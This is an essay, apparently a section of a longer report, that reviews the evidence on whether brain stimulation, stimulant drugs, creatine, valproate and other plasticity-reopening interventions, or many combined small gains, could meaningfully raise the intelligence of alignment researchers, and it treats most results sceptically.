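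*FAST* (Almquist, Mathan and colleagues, 2019) added a group that practised simple visual tasks. People who received random noise stimulation while playing a demanding game gained 0.3 SD more than that group, and 0.19 SD more than people who did nothing. With 91 people in the analysis, either difference could easily be chance. The people who did nothing also improved more than those who practised visual tasks, which suggests that the scores were noisy. Nobody played the game without stimulation, so the trial could not have shown whether the game or the stimulation was responsible for any gain.

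### What a faster sum would mean for a researcher

Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of random noise stimulation on mathematics learning in *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*. They divided 72 adults aged 18 to 30 into three equal groups. One received the noise over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps people hold and manipulate information. Another received it over the parietal cortex, further back, and the third received sham stimulation. Everyone learned two kinds of unfamiliar arithmetic for 30 minutes a day over five days. In calculation problems they applied a new rule, and in drill problems they memorised answers without knowing the rule.

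People who received frontal stimulation gave correct answers to calculation problems about 0.54 seconds faster than the sham group did (p < 0.01). Frontal stimulation had no clear effect on drill problems, and parietal stimulation had no clear effect on either type of problem.

The sham group started at about three seconds per calculation and got roughly 0.3 seconds faster each day through practice alone. The stimulation therefore helped less than two extra days of practice would have. The gap between the groups seemed to shrink by about 0.08 seconds a day, although that could be chance. If it did shrink, the stimulated group may have started out faster without learning any faster.

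The trial only partly replicated a 2013 study by Albert Snowball, Roi Cohen Kadosh and colleagues, which used the same arithmetic and found that frontal noise sped up both calculation and drill. In the few volunteers who came back six months later, the advantage in calculation had lasted. Zacharopoulos and colleagues replicated the effect on calculation but not on drill, and did not check how long it lasted.

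An alignment researcher who is already exceptional at mathematics would probably gain less than these volunteers. The noise helped people whose frontal and parietal areas were only weakly connected on a brain scan, and who would otherwise have learned slowly. People with stronger connections learned well without it, and it may even hold back people whose connections strengthen during training. Nobody has scanned alignment researchers for this, but people who learn mathematics easily seem more likely to have strong connections.

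If the result did apply to alignment researchers, they might learn an unfamiliar formal method a day or two sooner. That would be a small benefit, and it wouldn't mean they could prove harder theorems. The volunteers had unlimited time for each answer and repeated a problem until they got it right, so the experiment measured speed and could not have detected whether they became able to solve harder problems.

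### "Increasing IQ is trivial"

People usually score higher the second time they take an IQ test. They remember some answers, recognise the types of puzzle and spend less time on the instructions. In 2007, John Hausknecht and colleagues pooled 50 studies of mental ability tests and found an average practice effect of 0.26 SD, or about four IQ points. The effect was larger when people took the identical test again.

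In the well-known 2024 LessWrong post *Increasing IQ is trivial*, a user called George reported gaining about 13 IQ points in 14 days. He spent about three hours a day on near-infrared light, breathing and upside-down exercises, massage, meditation, supplements and other interventions. His average score on four IQ tests, taken before and after, rose by 8.5 points, or 12.6 without the verbal parts. His only control was a housemate, who gained 2 and 3.2 points respectively.

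Readers pointed out that he had used the same tests both times, that some of them showed the answers afterwards, and that he had spent at least as long on the second attempt while the housemate had spent less. One reader offered $100,000 for a method that convincingly raised his g by 20 IQ points. George replied that having a control accounted for the effect of practice, but one housemate's results cannot show how much practice helps other people.

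The sequel, *Increasing IQ by 10 points is possible*, reports results for three treated people and seven controls, after George persuaded two more people to complete the programme. On the non-verbal parts, the treated people gained 11.1 points on average, and the controls gained 7.0 just from retaking the tests. One control gained 14.2, more than anyone who was treated. Without George and his housemate, the average gains were 10.4 points for the two new participants and 7.6 for the six new controls. On the verbal parts, the controls gained 11 points while the treated group lost almost 4.

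George had offered the controls money for each point gained and thought this made the comparison especially strict. He may be right, but swings that size in so few people could hide a modest benefit or make one appear where there was none. The near-infrared light was the only part of the programme that resembled brain stimulation, so even a real gain would not show that stimulation caused it. About 20 people later joined a group to replicate the programme and received instructions from George, but none of them followed through.

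The most useful reply to the sequel came from someone who had helped with Quantified Mind, a website of short mental tests designed for repeated use. This reader said that practice usually affects scores more than any treatment does until a person has spent tens of hours on a test. Volunteers should therefore practise first, then go on and off the treatment several times, so that each person serves as their own control. In the website's experiments, almost nothing had raised scores except removing a handicap such as tiredness, alcohol or missing one's usual caffeine.

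### Removing obstacles without raising the ceiling

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, expects much the same of magnetic stimulation and ultrasound. He calls this "counting up from negative up to zero", and suggests the added noise might also jolt someone out of an unhelpful state.

Several experiments fit this view. In 2014 Amar Sarkar, Ann Dowker and Cohen Kadosh passed direct current over the prefrontal cortex while people did simple sums. People who were anxious about mathematics got faster, and those who weren't got slower. Jaeggi (2024), in *Maximizing cognitive training outcomes with simultaneous brain stimulation*, summarised four studies with 257 adults and reported that those who started with poorer working memory typically gained more. But *Boosting working memory* mentions a study in which current helped only people whose working memory was already good.

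Stimulation can also improve one ability at the expense of another, as Algernon's law would predict. Teresa Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013) taught volunteers a new set of number symbols. Current over the parietal cortex helped them learn the symbols but made using them less automatic, and current over the prefrontal cortex had the opposite effect.

Stimulation can still help people a great deal by removing obstacles to their work, and depression is the best example. In a trial by Eleanor Cole, Nolan Williams and colleagues, 29 people whose depression had resisted other treatment received ten sessions a day of real or sham magnetic stimulation for five days. About 79 per cent of those who had the real treatment recovered at some point in the next four weeks, against 13 per cent of those who had the sham. A depressed alignment researcher who recovered this way could get far more work done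 without any change in IQ.

### The case for more trials

*How about TMS/tFUS/tACS ⇒ "meditation"/reducing neural noise?*, a reply to Benson-Tilsen's overview, accepts that the effects so far are small. It argues for trying these methods anyway, because trying them costs little and reducing rumination is much more feasible than raising intelligence. The writer also suspects that ultrasound looks weak partly because experimenters have used cautious doses.

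The risks are modest compared with surgery. Electric stimulation mostly causes tingling and occasionally a skin burn. Magnetic stimulation can in rare cases trigger a seizure, so trials screen out people with epilepsy. Benson-Tilsen's main concern is that today's devices stimulate large areas imprecisely, and getting a small gain from them may teach researchers little about how to get a large one.

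Testing whether the small gain is real would be affordable. A simple trial would need about 930 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.13 SD. Paying all of them for ten hours, at the $11–20 an hour that the American laboratories in the *FAST* trial paid, would cost under $400,000, not counting staff and equipment. Letting people practise first and then alternating real and sham sessions would reduce the number needed.

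IQ tests would miss some of the possible benefits. As the Quantified Mind reader noted, taking a test wakes people up, so it measures something close to their best performance even on a bad day. A device that gave researchers more good days might not change their scores. To detect that benefit, a trial would have to follow their ordinary work for weeks, with real and sham stimulation in random order.

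The pessimists most want to improve people's ability to let go of a wrong idea, and one experiment came fairly close to testing this. In 2011 Richard Chi and Allan Snyder gave 60 volunteers a series of matchstick puzzles with the same kind of solution, then one that needed a different kind. Of those given current meant to quieten the left temporal lobe and excite the right, 60 per cent solved the new puzzle, compared with 20 per cent of those given a sham. Toshiyuki Aihara and colleagues later stimulated the right temporal lobe and found no significant effect on verbal insight puzzles, but their set-up was too different to settle whether the original result holds. A large replication would need many new volunteers, because the change in solution is unexpected only the first time.

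## Can drugs make healthy people smarter?

Existing drugs can keep tired people alert, and a few slightly improve memory or attention in people who have slept well. None has convincingly raised general intelligence in healthy adults. A more ambitious idea is to restore some of the capacity to learn that adults had as children. The best-known human evidence for this is a trial with 24 young men.

Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at the others. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. Dimitris Repantis and colleagues reviewed trials in healthy people in 2010 and found that modafinil improved wakefulness, memory and mental control in sleep-deprived volunteers, but only attention in rested ones. It might help a tired researcher meet a deadline, but it would mostly replace what a night's sleep would have provided.

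### Stimulants in people who have slept

Methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Both raise levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that carry signals between neurons and affect motivation and attention. Modafinil acts on dopamine more weakly, and pharmacologists are less sure how it works.

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones et al., 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared one of these drugs with a placebo in healthy, rested adults, mostly in their twenties. The table gives the difference between drug and placebo in SDs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

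| Ability tested | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests together | +0.12* | +0.21* | +0.21 |
| Recalling learned material | +0.09 | +0.43* | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | +0.42* | +1.08 |
| Holding back a wrong response | +0.27 | +0.27* | +0.21 |
| Updating working memory | +0.28* | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Spatial working memory | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |

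Effects of 0.12 and 0.21 SD would be about two and three IQ points, but the review covered memory, attention and mental control rather than general intelligence. Methylphenidate's effects on recall and sustained attention are the most solid results because, unlike modafinil's effect on updating, they would still be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of abilities tested.

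Roberts and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that dextroamphetamine does nothing for cognition and that researchers can probably drop it. Its overall estimate is the same as methylphenidate's, and the plausible range runs from −0.06 to 0.47, which is consistent with either a useful effect or none. For modafinil and methylphenidate, the true effects may be smaller than those in the table, because the team had to leave out 22 papers that lacked usable data, and many of those had reported no effect.

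Estimates have also fallen over time. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, quotes an effect of 1.4 SD for methylphenidate from Repantis's work, more than three times the largest methylphenidate effect in the table. Even so, it concludes that drugs are no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training.

Caffeine blocks adenosine, a chemical that builds up while people are awake and makes them sleepy. *Effects of Nutritional Interventions on Accuracy and Reaction Time*, a 2021 meta-analysis of studies relevant to athletes, soldiers and flight crews, found no overall effect of caffeine on speed or accuracy. *Caffeine and Cognitive Functions in Sports* (2021) reports that caffeine improved the accuracy of attention by 1.07 SD, but that estimate comes from two trials with 24 people in total, and its plausible range is 0.16 to 1.98. Caffeine trials are also hard to interpret because regular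 coffee drinkers who have to give up caffeine beforehand may only be recovering from withdrawal when they take the pill.

People who take stimulants tend to think the drugs work better than they do. In 2013 Irena Ilieva, Joseph Boland and Martha Farah gave 46 young adults mixed amphetamine salts and a placebo on different days. The drug made little difference to most of 13 measures, which included intelligence and creativity, but the volunteers believed they had done better on the drug. This is a problem for alignment research because, according to the alchemist argument, researchers already find it too hard to tell a good idea from one that merely feels good.

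Ordinary side effects matter too. *Safety of Stimulants Across Patient Populations*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that patients on stimulants were about twice as likely as those on placebo to have insomnia and three times as likely to lose their appetite. If a drug improves a researcher's attention for an afternoon but ruins their sleep that night, they could easily end up worse off.

### More effort on harder problems

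Most laboratory tests are short and simple. Bowman and her colleagues wanted something closer to real work, so they used the knapsack problem, in which a person has to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry.

Suppose the bag holds 10 kg. A lamp weighs 6 kg and is worth $66, and two clocks weigh 5 kg each and are worth $50 each. The best choice is to take both clocks, for $100. The lamp is worth more per kilogram, but packing it leaves too little capacity for either clock. With 10 or 12 items, there can be several misleading choices like the lamp, and people do best if they search systematically and are willing to abandon a choice that looked good.

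*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested 40 adults aged 18 to 35. Each made four visits, at least a week apart, and took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in random order, one per visit. At each visit they tried eight knapsack problems twice, without being told whether their answers were right.

People spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt when they took methylphenidate, and about 19 seconds longer when they took dextroamphetamine. They also moved more items in and out of the bag. Yet they found the best answer no more often than on placebo, and the average value of their bags was very slightly lower. Each move achieved less on all three drugs. Their first full bag was also less like the best one, which suggests that they were choosing more at random.

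People whose moves were better than average on placebo tended to make worse moves than average on the drugs, and vice versa. This pattern matters more for exceptional researchers than the average effect does. Chance variation between sessions could weaken the correlation between people's placebo and drug results, but would not normally make it negative.

The reversal needs replicating before anyone relies on it. Bowman and colleagues also found that people who did relatively well on methylphenidate did relatively badly on dextroamphetamine. This is hard to explain, since the two drugs act in similar ways, and a sample of 40 people can produce chance correlations. The doses were also at the high end of what doctors prescribe, so smaller ones might do less harm.

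A 2017 trial with chess players was slightly more encouraging. Andreas Franke and colleagues had 39 players take methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo and play more than 3,000 fifteen-minute games against a computer. On all three drugs, players thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time, and their overall results did not improve. When the team excluded games lost on time, methylphenidate and modafinil did improve scores. Excluding those games makes the drugs look better, since players are most likely to run out of time in difficult positions. But alignment researchers don't work against a chess clock, and thinking for longer could help those who tend to rush.

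### Why too much hurts as well as too little

The usual explanation for such mixed results is that the prefrontal cortex works best at intermediate levels of dopamine and noradrenaline. If there is too little of either, its neurons hold information weakly and attention wanders, while too much makes their signals noisy. A graph of performance against the level of either chemical therefore looks like an upside-down U.

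The shape determines who benefits. Suppose that performance falls with the square of the distance from the best level, and that a drug raises everyone's level by 4 units:

- Someone who starts 4 units below the best level ends up exactly on it and gains 16 points.
- Someone who starts 2 units below ends up 2 units above and gains nothing.
- Someone who starts at the best level ends up 4 units above it and loses 16 points.

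In this model, a drug helps only people whose starting level is below the best level by more than half of what the drug adds. People with ADHD probably start with low levels, which would explain why stimulants help them. In 2014 Nir Agay and colleagues reported that methylphenidate helped adults with poor baseline abilities whether or not they had ADHD.

If people who already think well tend to be near the top of the curve, drugs can help them only a little and could make their thinking worse. That would apply to most alignment researchers, though not to one who has ADHD or is short of sleep. The best level also seems to differ between mental functions, so the same dose could improve someone's attention and worsen their planning.

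Drugs may also show small effects in able people because the tests are too easy. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* (Batistela et al., 2016) found no effect on thinking, but many volunteers had scored at or near the maximum, which left little room for improvement. The volunteers did report feeling better. Easy tests don't explain the result of the knapsack trial, where people got only half the answers right and the drugs still did not help.

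### Creatine

Cells store creatine in a form that quickly rebuilds ATP, the molecule that powers most of what they do, so extra creatine might help neurons that are working hard. Athletes have taken it for decades, and it is cheap. In 2003 Caroline Rae and colleagues gave it to 45 young vegetarians and reported gains of about 1 SD in both working memory and reasoning. A gain that size, equivalent to 15 IQ points, would be extraordinary for a sports supplement, so the result needed to be tested in a larger trial.

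*The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive performance* (Sandkühler, Kersting and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 123 people. Everyone took creatine for six weeks and a placebo for six weeks, in random order. After each six-week period, they did a ten-minute set of Raven's matrices and a test of repeating digits backwards. About half were vegetarians, included because they might have more to gain, since dietary creatine comes mainly from meat and fish.

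People solved 0.23 more of the 20 matrices on creatine, worth about one IQ point, with a plausible range from about −1 to 3. They gained the equivalent of 2.5 IQ points on the digits test. Neither result was statistically significant, other tests of memory and attention showed no benefit, and vegetarians gained no more than anyone else. Side effects, most commonly digestive problems, occurred in 17 per cent of people on creatine and 4 per cent on placebo.

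The trial rules out an effect as large as Rae's, but not a small one. Sandkühler and colleagues calculated that their data fit a small benefit somewhat better than no benefit. Reliably detecting a gain of one IQ point with the same design would take more than 900 people. *Creatine and improvement in cognitive function*, a 2024 assessment of a proposed European health claim, describes two other trials that found no effect, a six-week trial in 30 young adults and a one-week trial in 67 children.

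### How a brain stops learning like a child's

Stimulants and creatine do not change the brain's wiring. The more ambitious proposals aim to make the wiring easier to change, as it is in early life during critical periods, when experience has lasting effects on how a part of the brain develops. For example, if a young child sees poorly with one eye, the visual cortex may come to favour the other, a condition called amblyopia that glasses alone may not correct later.

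Several changes help to close a critical period:

1. Experience strengthens some connections and the brain removes many of the others.
2. Nets of protein and sugar form around many of the neurons that inhibit their neighbours, and help to hold the remaining connections in place.
3. Myelin, the fatty insulation around axons, produces signals that discourage new growth.
4. Cells pack away some of the genes they used while the circuit was forming. DNA winds around proteins called histones, and small chemical tags on the histones loosen it so that the cell can read the genes there. Enzymes called histone deacetylases, or HDACs, remove the tags.

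Neuroscientists have reversed some of these changes in animals. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues injected the visual cortex of adult rats with an enzyme that dissolves the nets. When they closed one of a rat's eyes, its neurons shifted their responses towards the open eye, as they would in a young animal. The enzyme would be an unattractive treatment for healthy people because it has to be injected into the brain.

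Drugs that block HDACs are more practical, since people can swallow some of them. *Remodeling of retrotransposon elements during epigenetic induction of adult visual cortical plasticity* describes HDACs as one of the molecular "brakes" on the adult brain and notes that one of them, HDAC2, holds back memory formation in the hippocampus. In adult rodents, HDAC blockers have helped reverse amblyopia.

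Psychedelic drugs may also reopen a critical period. In 2023 Romain Nardou, Gül Dölen and colleagues reported that LSD, psilocybin and three other drugs restored a juvenile form of social learning in adult mice. In this very specific kind of learning, mice come to prefer bedding they associate with company. Benson-Tilsen's only advice on using psychedelics to raise intelligence was to "stop".

### Valproate and absolute pitch

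Valproate, a common treatment for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks HDACs. *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch* (Gervain, Vines and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the drug could help adults learn to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. About one person in 10,000 can do this, and most of them began music lessons before age six.

In one study, 24 volunteers with little or no musical training took pills for two weeks, half of them valproate and half a placebo. During the second week they watched a ten-minute video each day that paired six notes with names such as Sarah and David. They then heard 18 notes and had to name each one. Guessing would give three right answers on average. One volunteer's data were lost to a computer fault. Among the rest, the valproate group averaged 5.09 right answers and the placebo group 3.50, a statistically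 significant difference.

An average of 5.09 out of 18 is 28 per cent, while people with absolute pitch usually get 70 to 99 per cent. When 18 of the volunteers switched treatments and learned six new notes, the difference disappeared. Those now on valproate averaged 2.75 and those on placebo 3.33, both close to guessing. Gervain and colleagues suggest that memories of the first set of names interfered. They may be right, but the first result may also have been luck, which is a simpler explanation.

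The drug was also easy to recognise. Of the 18 people who took both treatments, 17 correctly guessed which was which, mostly because valproate made them drowsy or sick. They did not know what the experimenters expected, which reduces the risk that their guesses biased the results but does not remove it.

Later work has weakened the experiment's assumption that adults cannot learn absolute pitch, and that even a small improvement would therefore be a sign of a reopened critical period. *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults* (Van Hedger, Heald and Nusbaum, 2019) reported that some adults reached the level of people who have it naturally within eight weeks of training, without any drug, and that the best learner still had the skill four months later.

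Some adults can evidently still learn absolute pitch. Wong, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood*, trained 12 adult musicians for an average of 21 hours. Two of them learned to name all 12 notes quickly and accurately, and one of those two had not started music until the age of 24. Most of the musicians remained far from absolute pitch, however. They were also committed volunteers, and 35 of the 48 people who began did not complete enough training to take the final test.

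Valproate might still have helped, because its users had only about an hour of training. If so, it sped up something adults can already do, which is a more modest effect than restoring a lost ability. A repeat trial could give valproate and placebo to separate groups, as Gervain and colleagues recommended, and use a placebo that also causes drowsiness. The original difference was about 1 SD, but small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With about 64 people in each group, a new trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 SD.

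Even if the result were replicated, it would be about hearing, not reasoning. Children learn accents and musical notes more easily than adults do, but they are not better at philosophy or mathematics, and nobody knows whether the reasoning used in alignment research has a critical period that a drug could reopen.

### Looking for a master switch

Benson-Tilsen, posting as tsvibt, hopes for something more powerful than a drug that releases one brake. Genes work in networks, and a few signals can switch on a whole network. At puberty, for example, a few hormones set off coordinated changes throughout the body. If similar signals control how the brain develops, a treatment might use them to bring back childlike learning, or to make more of the brain behave like the parietal areas involved in problem-solving.

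Nobody has identified a signal that does either. The LessWrong writer who surveyed biological methods in August 2025 thinks AI could help find one. The proposed search would go roughly like this:

1. Researchers record which genes are active in individual brain cells from many people whose mental abilities they have also measured in detail.
2. They compare the cells of high and low performers, and work out which genes and proteins control the differences.
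3. An AI model trained on these data predicts what would happen if a drug raised or lowered each one in a particular type of cell.
4. Researchers search libraries of existing drugs for any that should push the low performers' pattern towards the high performers', and that can get into the brain.
5. They test the best candidates in people and use the results to improve the model.

A network reconstructed from 158 genes linked to IQ contains two proteins with unusually many connections. One of them, CREB1, controls a set of genes involved in forming memories. AI models trained on data from millions of cells can infer some of the links between genes. The survey also describes a machine-learning system that identified promethazine, an old antihistamine, as a possible treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Patients' records later supported this suggestion.

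The main shortage is data. Surgeons cannot remove brain cells from thousands of healthy volunteers, so most samples come from people who have died or needed an operation, and few of those people took detailed mental tests. The comparison would also show how high and low performers differ, but not which differences cause the gap in performance. Some of the gene activity that makes a brain capable may have happened before birth. An AI model can suggest which drugs to try first, but researchers still have to test them on people and wait for the results.

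Algernon's law is a particular problem for master switches. A single mutation can raise or lower the activity of a protein such as CREB1, so natural selection has had countless chances to act on different levels of activity. A temporary treatment might avoid this problem, because a brain that stayed childlike for a few months and then settled again would have been harder to evolve.

Reprogramming brain cells would be a more drastic step. The survey describes experiments on injured mice in which scientists used gene therapy to deliver NeuroD1 or Ascl1, proteins that switch on a neuron's genes, and apparently turned astrocytes, a type of support cell, into new neurons. This is only borderline non-genetic, since it adds working genes to adult cells. It also may not work as described, because in 2021 Lei-Lei Wang, Chun-Li Zhang and colleagues labelled the astrocytes beforehand and found that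 the supposedly new neurons had existed before the treatment.

Other laboratories have tried to make old brain cells behave like young ones without changing their type. In 2020 Alejandro Rodríguez-Matellán and colleagues did this in mice and reported better memory. Such a treatment might one day keep older researchers working well for longer, but it would not make them more capable than they were when young.

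### What a reopened brain might lose

tsvibt doubts that all learning windows can reopen. Loosening the nets lets existing connections change, but it cannot bring back a long-range connection that the brain removed in childhood. The animal experiments have succeeded mostly where the useful connections were weakened rather than missing. Amblyopia is a good example, since the weaker eye is still wired to the cortex.

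Loosening connections could also damage the memories they store. In 2018 Elise Thompson and colleagues taught rats to fear a visual signal, waited several weeks, and then dissolved the nets in part of the visual cortex. The rats had trouble recalling the fear. A researcher's expertise also consists of old memories, so a treatment that made new ideas easier to learn could weaken the knowledge needed to judge them.

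The harm is not inevitable. Carola Romberg and colleagues found in 2013 that mice with weakened nets remembered familiar objects longer than normal mice did. The effect probably depends on the brain region and the kind of memory, which is a reason to avoid a pill that acts on the whole brain.

The risk of psychosis is harder to judge. In 2010 Harry Pantazopoulos and colleagues found far fewer nets than usual in two brain regions of people with schizophrenia. The illness or its treatment may have caused the loss, so this does not show that dissolving nets would cause psychosis. But the nets surround neurons that inhibit their neighbours, and weakening that inhibition could also cause seizures. The survey adds that many of the signals that make neurons grow also drive cancer.

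A person would also have to spend the reopened period learning something. Children need years of daily practice to learn a language. The person would presumably pick up bad habits as readily as good ones. Nobody knows what a researcher should study during those months to become better at alignment, or which teachers to trust with someone so impressionable.

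## Could many small gains add up to a large one?

The drugs and stimulators tested so far add a fraction of an SD at best, mostly to memory or attention. Some people would still combine several gains of that size and spread them widely. Benson-Tilsen argued in a 2026 essay that most new effort should go into methods that could eventually add well over 2 SDs. He classes gains under 1 SD as weak, those over 2.5 SDs as strong and those in between as medium, though he calls the cut-offs arbitrary.

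In *Three Ways to Advance Science*, Bostrom (2008) made the classic case for small gains. He imagined a cheap, safe drug that improved all-round mental performance by 1 per cent. Hardly anyone taking it would notice, but if the world's 10 million scientists all took it, science would speed up about as much as if there were 100,000 more scientists.

The same drug would do much less for alignment. About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, so by Bostrom's reckoning it would be worth six extra researchers. His calculation also assumes that small contributions to research add up. The pessimists think alignment needs ideas that nobody now alive is able to have. If they are right, six more researchers with today's abilities would change little.

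### What half an SD does to the top of the curve

A small average gain can have a large effect on rare levels of ability, because the normal curve falls so steeply. Benson-Tilsen's example is a method that adds 0.5 SD to the g of a random 10 per cent of people:

1. An IQ of 160 is 4 SDs above the mean, and about 1 person in 31,600 reaches it.
2. Anyone who starts at 3.5 SDs or more (an IQ of 152.5) will now reach it too. About 1 person in 4,300 starts that high.
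3. Dividing 31,600 by 4,300 gives 7.3, so an IQ of 160 becomes about seven times commoner among users.
4. The other 90 per cent of people stay as they were. Overall, the number above 160 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.3, or about 1.6 times what it was.

The multiplier increases with the threshold's distance from the mean. The height of the curve at *x* SDs is proportional to e^(−*x*²/2), so a small gain of *d* SDs multiplies the number of people above a high threshold *x* by roughly e^(*xd* − *d*²/2). For *x* = 4 and *d* = 0.5, this formula gives 6.5, a little below the exact figure. At an IQ of 130 (*x* = 2), the exact multiplier for the same gain is only 2.9.

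Benson-Tilsen compares this with a method that adds 3 SDs but reaches only 1 per cent of people. Its users need to start only 1 SD above average to reach an IQ of 160, and about one person in six starts at least that high. An IQ of 160 or more therefore becomes about 5,000 times more common among users and about 50 times more common overall. The table applies both examples to a world of 8 billion people.

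| Level | Nobody enhanced | 10% of people gain 0.5 SD | 1% of people gain 3 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 SDs or more | 253,000 people | 414,000 | 13 million |
| 6 SDs or more | 8 | 22 | 108,000 |
| 7 SDs or more | 0.01 | 0.04 | 2,500 |

Even if everyone on Earth used the weak method, it would produce fewer people above 160 than the strong method would if 1 per cent of people used it. Benson-Tilsen's very rough rule is that a weak method needs at least 100 times as many users as a strong one to have the same effect on the top of the distribution. In this example it needs nearly 800 times as many.

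He also thinks that a weak method used by only a few hundred people would hardly matter. That is probably true of a few hundred random people, but less obviously true of alignment researchers. Nobody has tested their IQs, so suppose for illustration that the 600 average 135, with an SD of 10 points. About four would then be above 160. If all 600 gained 7.5 points (half a population SD), that number would rise to about 24. A worldwide programme that reached a random tenth of the researchers would raise it only to about six, though it would also create many more people to recruit from.

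A developer who cared only about alignment should therefore start with existing alignment researchers. But the best of the 600 would go from an IQ of about 166 to about 174, which is still short of 205, the IQ 7 SDs above the mean.

### What the arithmetic assumes

These calculations assume that g follows the normal curve far into the tail. Test makers adjust IQ scores to fit the curve, so we can't use the scores to check whether the underlying ability fits it too. If the ability that a score of 160 is supposed to represent were twice as common as the curve predicts, and the number of people above 152.5 were as predicted, the multiplier of 7.3 would halve.

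They also assume that half an SD is the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a critique of a method for diagnosing learning disabilities, argues that IQ scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they give people's order but not the distances between them. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, similarly criticized training studies that treated points on a test like inches or grams.

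Most importantly, the gain has to be as large for people at the top as for everyone else. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview guessed that gene editing might add 2 or 3 SDs to an average adult but only 0.2 or 0.3 to someone already at 6 SDs. Benson-Tilsen expected returns to diminish, but far less steeply. Stimulants seem to help people less the better they already think. If a method added 0.5 SD to the average user but only 0.1 SD to those near the top, an IQ of 160 would become only about 5 per cent more common overall.

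The rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century is a rough test of whether small gains add up. American scores rose by about 3 points a decade for about a century, or 30 points (2 SDs) in total, according to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*. On a normal curve, that should have made people who would have scored at least 160 by the old standard about 700 times more common. Nobody has noticed a similar increase in the number of scientists as able as Einstein, and an editorial in a psychology journal, *Why Real-World Problems Go Unresolved and What We Can Do about It*, lists pollution, inequality and nuclear weapons among the problems that remained despite the rise. The most likely explanation is that much of the rise was in test performance rather than general intelligence (g).

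### Why 7 SDs, and how would anyone know?

Benson-Tilsen, posting as tsvibt, got his target of 7 SDs from the same curve. He put 6 SDs at one person in a billion, so about eight people alive should be at that level. They have not solved alignment, although most of them have probably never tried. At 7 SDs, or one in a trillion, the expected number of people alive is close to zero. Even among the roughly 117 billion people ever born, the expected number is about 0.15. The target is therefore probably beyond anyone in history.

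If Anyone Builds It probably refers to a similar level and, like Benson-Tilsen, calls for a large number of such people. One reader of his overview thought a single person at 7 SDs might be enough, since Einstein reached general relativity long before a large team would have. Benson-Tilsen replied that one person can do and attend to only one thing at a time, and might not want to work on alignment. He would rather have many such people as "lottery tickets".

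IQ tests stop working long before 7 SDs. A test maker typically sets the scale by testing about 2,000 people, and only about one such sample in 16 would contain anyone at or above 4 SDs. Higher scores come from extrapolation. Two people who answer every question correctly also get the same score, however much their abilities differ. *Guinness World Records* dropped its category for the highest IQ in 1990 because such scores were too unreliable.

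Researchers could still test a strong method on people of average intelligence, since tests can at least roughly measure a rise in IQ from 100 to 145. They would have to judge from a person's work whether the same method had raised that person's IQ from 160 to 205.

### Do small gains stack?

Ten gains of 0.1 SD would make 1 SD if they added up. Benson-Tilsen doubts that they would, because many weak methods act through the same channel. For example, people who already take one stimulant soon reach the point where another makes their thinking worse. Suppose the first method adds 0.1 SD and each later one adds 80 per cent as much as the one before. The total is 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …), which never exceeds 0.5 SD, however many methods a person combines.

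Gains are more likely to add up when the methods work in different ways. Caffeine and a good night's sleep both help, and a drug that sped up learning might help someone get used to a brain implant sooner. But somebody has to develop each new method, so combining more of them takes more work.

A few trials have compared combinations with simpler programmes. *Enhanced Learning through Multimodal Training* reports that, in the Illinois trial, adding exercise and brain stimulation to mental training helped people learn the trained skills. The additions did not help with anything else.

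*Enhanced physical and cognitive performance in active duty Airmen* describes a 12-week trial in which 148 members of the US Air Force exercised and drank either a nutritional supplement or a placebo. The supplement group improved 9.0 per cent more on working memory and became 7.7 per cent faster on a test of fluid intelligence. This is the most encouraging of the trials because the placebo makes it a fair test of adding one method to another. The placebo group's accuracy on the fluid intelligence test rose 19.5 per cent, but some of that could be due to practice at the test, since no group went without exercise.

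*A Comparison of the Effects of Short-Term Physical and Combined Multi-Modal Training* found the opposite in a trial with 102 employees of a car manufacturer. Strength training improved short-term and working memory on tasks that people had not practised, while a programme that mixed movement with mental exercises improved only the trained tasks. Combining methods can evidently help or make no difference, and none of these trials comes close to showing a medium gain in g.

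Weak methods often work by repairing a problem, which also limits how much their gains can add up. Treating a sleep problem and correcting a poor diet might both help the same person, but together they can only bring that person back to normal. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of lead in drinking water, which can be removed only once.

### Are weak methods any easier to find?

Benson-Tilsen calls the idea that weak methods are easier to develop than strong ones "somewhat of a mirage". He thinks that once researchers have good reason to believe a method raises general intelligence at all, they can probably make it stronger. His example is embryo selection, in which parents choose among a few embryos by polygenic score. The expected gain is small, but the data that justify it also justify much larger genetic changes.

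Weak methods without such a basis may teach researchers very little. If extra blood flow to the brain helped slightly, nobody would expect ten times the blood flow to help ten times as much. Small effects are also hard to detect, particularly for amateurs, who can fool themselves or score higher just because they have practised the test. Getting people to adopt a method is hard too. Sleep is free, yet at least a quarter of American adults sleep badly, and wearing electrodes on the head for 40 minutes a day would be about as inconvenient as going to bed on time.

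His argument is partly circular. If any weak method with good evidence behind it counts as an early version of a strong one, the methods left in the weak class will look poor. He partly admits this problem, warning that his idea of a weak method was muddled, and he was still dissatisfied with the essay when he published it.

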